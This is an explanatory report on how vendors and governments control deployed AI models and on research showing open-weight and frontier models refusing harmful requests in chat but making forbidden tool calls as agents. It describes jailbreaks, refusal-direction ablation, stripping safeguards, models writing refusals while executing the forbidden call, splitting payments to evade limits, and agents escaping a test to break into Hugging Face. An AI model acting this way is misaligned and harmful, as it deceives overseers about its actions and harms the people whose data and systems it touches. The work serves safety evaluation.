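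Anthropic had stated that it has no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having access to the copy already running.

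The argument about new versions is technically sound, since no available test can rule out a backdoor. But it applies to every vendor whose next model the Pentagon might install. A vendor planning sabotage would also have had good reason to sign the contract quietly. So the evidence that Anthropic in particular would poison a model is weak, although the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law didn't require such evidence.

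Another argument for the designation doesn't depend on sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful uses. A commander might hesitate to rely on a tool whose supplier objects to the mission. But the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed its right to do so.

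The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse expected the full court to rehear the case because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

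### An order to withdraw two models

While Anthropic was arguing that it couldn't switch off Claude in classified networks, it switched off two other models for all its customers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the order as applying to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order arrived in the afternoon and both models were offline by that night.

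Anthropic cut off Americans too, because it had no time to work out which users were foreign. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the government eased the order on 26 June, allowing more than a hundred companies and some government agencies to use Mythos 5. It then lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July. Vendors may therefore find it much easier to control access by organisation than by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need nationality-based access controls, which would make a narrower cut-off easier next time.

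A European insurer that had just moved its claims letters to Fable 5 would have lost access to the model that Friday night, for reasons unrelated to insurance. Choosing a vendor in a friendly country would not have protected it. The order covered only two models, so the insurer could have kept working if it had already tested one that was not covered.

Anthropic's statements about classified networks are consistent with its actions in June. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because customers' requests went through systems it controlled. In the classified deployment, the Pentagon and its contractors controlled the running copy.

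### What a government could compel

The deployment limits what a government can order a vendor to do. If the vendor runs the model, an order could cover any change a host can make, but if a cloud provider runs it, the government would have to direct the order to that provider. In February 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the General Services Administration removed Claude from USAi, the platform through which it offers models to other agencies.

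Governments can also try to force a vendor to supply a model. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its restrictions, but he didn't carry out the threat. Such an order could have removed the two prohibitions from the contract, but it wouldn't have changed the weights of a copy already in use. If training had made Claude refuse a task, somebody would have had to train a replacement.

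China's intelligence law imposes a broad duty to cooperate, which raises the fear that the authorities could secretly order a Chinese vendor to give worse code to a particular defence supplier or slanted answers to a group of exiles. The vendor has the technical means to do this to API customers.

The publicly known cases of deliberate remote control involve withdrawn access, regional blocks and prompts that affected all users of a product. No public case shows a foreign vendor secretly changing a model's behaviour for chosen API users. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for anyone who mentioned certain subjects, but the researchers ran the weights themselves, so the finding doesn't show remote changes or the targeting of chosen users.

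The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, since a careful vendor could target a few customers and leave them little evidence. How seriously an operator should take the possibility depends on who might want to harm it. A foreign government has little to gain from spoiling an insurer's claims letters, but it might gain a great deal from a flaw in a power company's software.

### What leverage survives self-hosting

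If the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer can't add to the insurer's prompt or cancel its API key. Some people argue that the developer still has leverage through the licence, which sets the legal terms for using the weights. At worst, the developer might declare the insurer in breach and demand that it stop using the model.

That threat works only if the insurer has broken a condition of the licence, the developer finds out, and a court with power over the insurer enforces the terms. Most of the popular Chinese models have licences with few conditions to break. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright grant is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. The developer can put stricter terms on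 its next model, but they won't apply to copies that people already hold under an earlier licence.

Other licences give the developer more legal leverage. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Meta's Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. It also lets Meta terminate the agreement if a licensee breaks its terms, and the licensee must then delete the model. A cloud provider that sells access to Llama has reason to take these terms seriously, because its breach would be public and it has assets worth suing for. Meta would have a hard time discovering a breach on an insurer's private server.

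A licence can reserve powers that the developer has no way to use. The original licence for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if somebody broke its rules, but the downloaded weights gave the licensor no way to do so. Anthropic likewise could not use the software to enforce the prohibitions in its Pentagon contract. Contract terms can still matter to a government buyer, because the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's insistence on them as part of the risk.

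A developer probably has more leverage over self-hosters through models it has not yet released. It can stop publishing weights or keep its best model for its own API, as Alibaba did in 2025 with Qwen3-Max. The insurer would keep the copy it has, which should draft letters as well in three years as it does now if someone keeps the policy terms in its prompt up to date. A team defending a network against AI-assisted attacks is in a weaker position because its opponents will be using newer models.

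Replacing a model also takes time, which gives the current supplier some leverage. Even after calling Claude an unacceptable risk, the Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove it, and Hegseth said Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months. An insurer that hosts its own copy of a model can't lose it overnight, so it can keep using the old model to write letters while it tests a replacement.

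## Misuse after the weights have been released

A developer has almost no control over an insurer that runs a downloaded model, and no more over a fraud ring or a gang of hackers that runs the same one. In this threat model, the attacker is the operator, who fully controls the weights and the machine they run on, and the people who need protection are outsiders.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

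Developers try to prevent misuse with two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusals and other protective behaviour trained into the weights. System-level safeguards are outside the weights and include classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and the power to close an account.

A host can catch misuse that the model wouldn't refuse, because a single request often looks innocent. Someone who asks about a flaw in a hospital's software may well be its administrator. If the same account asks about the software of 300 hospitals, the host has reason to investigate, but the model may have access to only one conversation at a time.

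Model-level safeguards travel with the file, and system-level safeguards stay with whoever runs them.

| Safeguard | Vendor-hosted | Third-party-hosted | Self-hosted by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In place | In place if the host serves the official weights | In the file, but the attacker can remove them |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | In place | In place | In place, though the attacker can supply documents |
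| Filters on requests and answers | If the vendor runs them | If the host runs them | None |
| Monitoring and bans | Possible | Possible | None |
| Correcting a flaw | For all users at once | When the host installs the new version | Only if the attacker wants it |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Possible at that host | Impossible |

Publishing the weights also weakens the safeguards on the vendor's own service. A customer banned from that service, who would have lost access to a closed model, can download the weights or go to a less careful host.

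Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that anyone can trivially switch such a filter off, but that it still helps against accidents and unsophisticated users. The insurer would leave it on because it doesn't want to send claimants dangerous advice.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data resists malicious fine-tuning better than adding defences after training. UK AISI, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found it over ten times more effective. It probably works better for biology than for hacking. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes its models' weights, points out that much biological knowledge comes from particular documents, which a developer can leave out. Hacking draws more on general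 programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

### How well trained refusals hold

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every harmful request put to it directly. When the researchers tried to get round the refusals, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and the model stayed nearly as capable as before. One of the jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to drop its refusals) had already been shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one unchanged.

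The researchers did this through DeepSeek's own API, so any filters the company ran there also failed. The result is therefore as much a criticism of the hosted service as of open weights. Closed models have similar weaknesses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix those models for every user, whereas DeepSeek can fix its API but not the copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded.

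GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, resisted misuse better in chat, but not when it worked as an agent. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), public jailbreaks often made its answers to malicious questions less detailed. But the agency warns that "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted", however robust they are. An attacker who has the weights can alter the model. CAISI tested only unaltered weights, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

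### Kimi K3 before and after 27 July

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, while the model was still available only from a host, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The hosting arrangements limited them to a small set of tests.

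They used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. They also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Attacking it involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
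| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never ran code of the attacker's choosing on the target, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks if somebody directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

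These figures compare what the models can do, which differs from what a criminal could get from them. The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, a version ordinary customers don't get. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. An attacker with an ordinary account might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model.

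In these tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the network. Publishing the weights on 27 July therefore removed no working barrier to those tasks, but Moonshot gave up the chance to build one. Until then, it could have added a filter or retrained the model for every user, banned an account, or withdrawn the service. The tests don't show whether Moonshot was looking for abuse or would have banned an attacker it found.

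The release also let attackers work unobserved. If Kimi K3 has a 10% chance of completing an attack on a network like the simulated one, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A host might notice one account trying to break into networks 22 times, but nobody is watching a private copy. The 10% is a rough estimate from one success in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. On a real network, the early failures might also alert the defenders.

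Few people can run Kimi K3 at home, because its 2.8 trillion parameters make for a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. A smaller group would probably have to rent the model from a cloud provider, which could monitor the group's use and ban it. But a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and publish the modified weights for people who couldn't have done it themselves.

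### What defenders gain

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known example of a defender needing open weights. An autonomous AI agent got into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, took several credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

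The company's staff first tried leading models behind commercial APIs. The investigation required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the attacker's data, or the stolen credentials it referred to, left the company.

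Keeping sensitive data in-house matters as much as avoiding refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register for access to their models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A company that had registered in advance might have avoided the blocks, but it would still have had to send its passwords and logs to a vendor during a break-in.

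Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before they need it, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". At the time, it didn't know which model the attacker had used. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the attack came from OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test in which the company had turned off their safeguards. OpenAI had never published the weights of those models, whereas the model that helped with the cleanup was open-weight.

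Few victims have Hugging Face's engineers and hardware, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital or a small insurer could do as much with the same weights. They may benefit indirectly if security companies use open models to find flaws and sell better products. They may also benefit from having more suppliers to fall back on if a vendor withdraws a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

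Kimi K3's strong results alarmed US officials and the model's American rivals, and some officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face, responded on 24 July with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A later copy lists more than 200 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

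The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes a ban, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that outsiders can examine open models and fix their weaknesses, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders don't detect. It also argues that relying on a few closed models would leave the economy with single points of failure.

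Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He added that such testing would have to be global to work, and would need China's agreement.

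Both sides reject a ban, but they disagree about whether wide access favours defenders. The letter says open-source software shows that it does, because many people looking at the same code found and fixed its flaws. Amodei thinks wide access to AI is at least as likely to favour attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

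The comparison with open-source software works reasonably well for finding bugs. If a model finds a flaw in a browser, the maker can send a fix to every user within days. The comparison works badly for biology, because nobody can send out a fix for the human immune system. Even in computing, many victims are slow to adapt. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, says hospitals can't change as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can switch tactics in a week.

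Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that become more valuable when good models are free. OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, but three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

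A common objection to Amodei's proposal is that testing an open model is pointless if anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers that people can also undo a closed model's safeguards, and that this is no reason to leave them out. A better answer is that a tester can remove the refusals first and then measure what the model can do, since those are the capabilities an attacker with the weights would have.

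### How much risk a release adds

That kind of test still needs something to compare the result with. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the difference between two situations:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it does not.

The second quantity isn't zero, because attackers have other tools. Small open-weight models have been able to write a convincing fake claims letter about a burst pipe for years, so publishing Kimi K3 added almost nothing to what the fraud ring could already do.

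Thinking Machines applied this reasoning to its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests and tested these on weapons and hacking tasks. These versions did no better than open-weight models already available. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

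For hacking, Kimi K3's release added more than Inkling's, though not much. The best downloadable alternative was GLM-5.2, which scored eight percentage points lower on ExploitBench and completed six fewer steps on the simulated network. An attacker may care more about the one complete run than about the averages, since a partial break-in can be of very little use.

Small capability gains can also accumulate across releases. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The best closed models in the same comparison scored above 76%. Three successive releases that each added ten points would have produced the same 30-point gain over GLM-5.2, and each could have passed as a modest step beyond what was already available. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review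 the cumulative trend as well as each release. A fixed capability limit would account for cumulative gains more reliably than comparing each release with the best model already available for download.

A stronger closed model is a poor baseline because its host can refuse requests, monitor use and ban users, but it gives some idea of what later open-weight models may be able to do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.3 fits that pattern, as its 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, although the two tests differed in their details.

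Withholding a model's weights gives defenders time to prepare, even if a similar model will be free to download within months. Some people still consider it futile. Uren (2026) argued this in June about Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. A delay of months is very useful to a browser maker with a list of flaws to fix, but much less useful against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for. A dangerous biological capability therefore calls for more caution than a hacking capability with the same lead over open models.

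Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 to try to give defenders a little time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It planned to publish the weights about two weeks after launch, once it had finished its safety evaluation. Two weeks is enough to fix some software flaws, but many organisations take longer to install the fixes.

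The weights of GLM-5.3 are now public, and the model card shows about 410,000 downloads in one month. That number doesn't measure how many people use the model or what they use it for. If a government decided that the model was too dangerous, it could still act against download sites and cloud providers, as MacCarthy proposes. That would make the model harder to find and rent, but copies on private servers would keep working.

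## Why a model that refuses in chat may act when given tools

An attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, but may not need to. When CAISI sent the unaltered model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks in chat, it refused most of them. When CAISI gave it tools and ten browser-attack tasks from ExploitBench, it refused none, although each task could run to 300 messages.

Tools may not be the reason GLM-5.2 refused in chat but acted when given tools, because the requests were different too. CAISI wrote the chat requests to have a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. An ExploitBench task supplies the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and a legitimate security researcher might start from the same materials. GLM-5.2 may simply refuse people who say they mean harm. To separate the effect of tools from the effect of framing, researchers have to test the same request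 with and without tools.

### One request, with and without tools

In a matched-request experiment, researchers test the same weights with the same harmful intent, once in ordinary chat and once with tools. Early experiments found a large gap in compliance. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites one in which GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests in chat and 74% when it controlled a web browser.

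*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and extra pressure, such as a claim to be a senior physician with override access. The tools could, for example, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade.

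Another model judged whether each chat answer was a refusal. For the runs with tools, a short program checked every call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving the approval field blank.

The main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat whose tool-enabled run makes an unsafe call:

D = |{t ∈ R : unsafe(t)}| / |R|.

Here R is the set of requests the model refused in chat, unsafe(t) means the model made a forbidden call when given request t with tools, and the vertical bars denote the number of requests in a set. The measure leaves out requests the model would have answered in chat, so a model can't get a high score just by refusing very little.

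In chat, Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests (75.3%). When given tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289 (51.9%). Under extra pressure, that share rose to 65.7%.

The published rates imply that Qwen made an unsafe call on about 62% of the other 95 requests, the ones it hadn't refused in chat, compared with 51.9% of those it had refused. A refusal in chat was therefore a weak predictor of what Qwen would do with tools. It was a better predictor for the other models, as the last two columns show (the final column is derived from the published rates).

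| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Llama's row warrants caution because its overall rate of unsafe calls was 29% in this comparison but between 45% and 61% in the same team's other experiments, which used smaller samples of prompts.

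### Models that seldom use their tools

Command-R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, which makes it look like the safest of the five models, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. An operator who switched from Qwen to Command-R would see fewer dangerous calls, but the agent would often fail to do its job. Telling it to use tools more would remove some of the safety, since Command-R's conditioned divergence rose from 8% to 18% with a system prompt that encouraged tool use.

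The same problem affects comparisons of much stronger models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers gave the models mock tools in six regulated fields and tried to talk them into forbidden actions. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided every forbidden call in 80% of runs, while the other five did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided every forbidden call only 11% to 24% of the time.

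A model given tools can also cause harm through its written answers, without using the tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool for fetching it. Mistral-7B gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge to about 60% of the requests. It fetched the page for only 8% of them, so a test that counted only tool calls would have rated it the safest of the seven.

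### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira looked for runs in which the model's final text refused the request but the model had also attempted a forbidden call. Every run had tools, so the paper does not measure conditioned divergence, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as a comparison of chat with tools.

All six models had runs in which they attempted a forbidden tool call but refused in their final text. GPT-5.2 was the most extreme. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, it refused in its final text in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. Claude's rate under the same prompt was 7%.

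Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. The model makes its tool calls before it writes its final text, so it may fetch a record, read it and then decline to pass it on. In a real system, the query would already have run, but the person asking would not receive the data.

Other cases are harder to excuse. In one transcript published by Gupta and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B was asked to "quietly" pull a patient's full record without an access request. The model wrote that it could not do this, citing privacy and ethics, but in the same turn it called the patient-record tool with protected health information switched on. Nawal and colleagues found that 33.6% of the tool calls their models made on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

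Claude failed differently in a run about managing servers. In its written reasoning, it recognized the prompt as a jailbreak and listed reasons not to comply. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission, and requested four passwords and keys for live systems. Software blocked the requests in that run, but the same calls would have succeeded in the runs without such software.

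A log of the model's replies is a poor record of what an agent did. If an agent opens a claimant's file and then refuses the request in its reply, an insurer that searches its logs for refusals could wrongly count the file as protected.

### The refusal direction

To explain the gap, researchers have looked inside the models. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

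r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests).

The refusal direction, r, is a direction in a chat model's activation space. A request's refusal score is how far the activations it produces lie along r. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing the component along r from a chat model's activations effectively disabled its refusals, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

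Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the refusal score in *Tool Specifications Matter* to find which part of an agent's input makes it refuse less. They took 400 harmful requests and made a harmless version of each, changing as little as possible. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of them as an agent.

They then started from the chat input and added the parts of an agent's input one at a time, measuring at each step how well the refusal score separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

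| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 |
| Chat plus a description of the agent's role | 0.933 |
| The above plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 |
| The above plus tool descriptions in structured format | 0.740 |
| The same, with the tool descriptions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |
| The same, in structured format but with nonsense words | 0.776 |

The structured format is JSON, which here lists each tool's name, purpose and inputs using nested brackets and labelled fields. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text with the same meaning restored most of the lost separation. Replacing the words with nonsense while keeping the brackets and fields restored very little. The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do. A chat prompt padded to the same length still scored 0.916, so length doesn't explain the loss. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same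 pattern.

Pan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training causes this difference. Models learn to use tools from many examples in which a structured description is followed by a tool call, so the format itself may become a cue to act.

Better separation inside the model doesn't guarantee more refusals, so the team also tested whether changing the model's activations would change its behaviour. They calculated the average change in activations that the structured format caused and subtracted it while Llama was responding to harmful requests. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. When they subtracted twice as much, 77.5% of the output was unusable.

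They also built a safeguard called SafeKeep, which asks the same model to judge each request with the tools described in plain text. If the model considers the request safe, the agent continues with the usual structured descriptions. Across four models, average refusals on AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents, rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. An otherwise identical check that used structured descriptions reached only 45.0%, so the extra check alone does not explain the gain. But GPT-5.4-mini refused fewer of the harmful tasks with the plain-text check (57.4%) than with the structured one (66.4%).

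If this account is right, the weights make the model less likely to refuse when it is given structured tool descriptions, and the deployment determines whether it is given them. The insurer would copy this tendency to its own servers along with the weights, but would see no sign of it until somebody connected a tool.

### Visible tools before any instruction to act

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) divided the move from chat to agent into smaller steps and tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm requests with no hint of a particular tool.

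Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the harmful requests in plain chat and 96% when a system prompt described it as an autonomous agent. With the tools visible but an instruction to answer in ordinary prose, it refused 55%. That fell to 40% when the system prompt also told it to use tools where possible, and to 10% when the request itself included an instruction to use them. All eight models refused less often in the last condition than in the first, with drops of 16 to 84 percentage points.

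The team also tested whether the models still represented harmful requests as harmful when they had tools. They built a direction like the refusal direction from harmful and benign chat requests, then used it to score inputs with tools for harm. The scores still separated harmful from benign requests fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. But at the same harm score, a model was less likely to refuse when it had tools. The difference was greatest for requests that scored as only mildly harmful.

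Pan and colleagues describe a weaker refusal signal, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues describe a higher threshold the signal must cross. Either change would produce fewer refusals, and both may occur at once. The distinction matters for designing a repair because, if the information about harm is still present in the model, a monitor could read it and stop the tool call without retraining the model.

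### What one direction leaves unexplained

A weakened refusal signal seems to be only part of the cause, because restoring it prevented only some of the unsafe calls. For each request with tools, Gupta and colleagues reset the activations along the refusal direction to their value in the matching chat. This prevented 24% of Qwen3-14B's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's and 13% of Llama's. It prevented 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call. When a model still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time.

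The refusal score is more useful as a warning. In all five models, a low score predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86.

The repairs may have failed partly because the direction was poorly chosen. Removing it from Qwen should have reduced refusals in chat but raised them from 78% to 94%, so it can't be the main thing that produces refusals in that model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Resetting a single direction would then leave the others unchanged.

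Nawal and colleagues found an equally uneven link between written refusals and tool calls. Pushing activations along the direction for written refusals cut harmful calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, compared with a push in a random direction, but increased them by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained each model on 80 examples of written refusals that contained no tool calls. Harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 points in three models that still used the tool normally for benign requests, but two other models stopped using it for benign requests altogether. Training a model to refuse in words can therefore carry over to its actions, but a developer would have to test whether it had.

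### Tool names, small models and mock tools

Several features of these experiments could exaggerate the gap, most obviously the wording of the requests. Gupta and colleagues named particular tools in the tool-enabled versions but not in the chat versions. "Use the case-file search tool" encourages a tool call more strongly than a general question about the file does, so part of Qwen's 51.9% may come from the wording.

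The gap between refusing in chat and acting with tools also appears in experiments that control for wording, so wording can't account for all of it. Rodríguez and colleagues excluded requests that hinted at a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario with and without tool names, and only GPT-5.2's behavior differed significantly between the two versions, by ten percentage points.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested identical prompts with and without a tool for transferring money. Their simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting payments to get round the limit. Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules in its text-only answers. With the tool, it attempted or made a forbidden transfer in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. In one example, it refused to move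 $2,000 in chat but sent two payments of $1,000 when it had the tool. An insurer whose agent can pay up to £500 should test whether the agent splits larger payments in the same way. The requests were ordinary business ones, so the experiment measures whether a model keeps to a limit more than whether it refuses to help a criminal.

It is also unclear whether the gap will last, because most of the work on activations uses models that are small or old by late-2026 standards. The best evidence on newer models comes from *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026), which tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, with and without five harnesses built for scientific work. GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the direct requests by itself and 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent, but another harness, STELLA, did not raise the rate. For the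 newer GPT-6-Luna, none of the five harnesses raised the rate for direct requests.

That is real progress, but it did not hold up against a persistent attacker. An automated attack that rewrites a request after each refusal succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% inside the harnesses. The researchers ran this attack only once for each combination, so the exact figures are uncertain. They also don't know which parts of a harness cause the change, which is one reason to report the harness used in an evaluation.

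Because the tools were mock tools, the reported rates measure only attempted harm. Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without carrying them out, and the tools in *Mind the GAP* return invented data to any caller. Some unsafe calls used made-up identifiers such as "12345", which a real patient database would probably reject.

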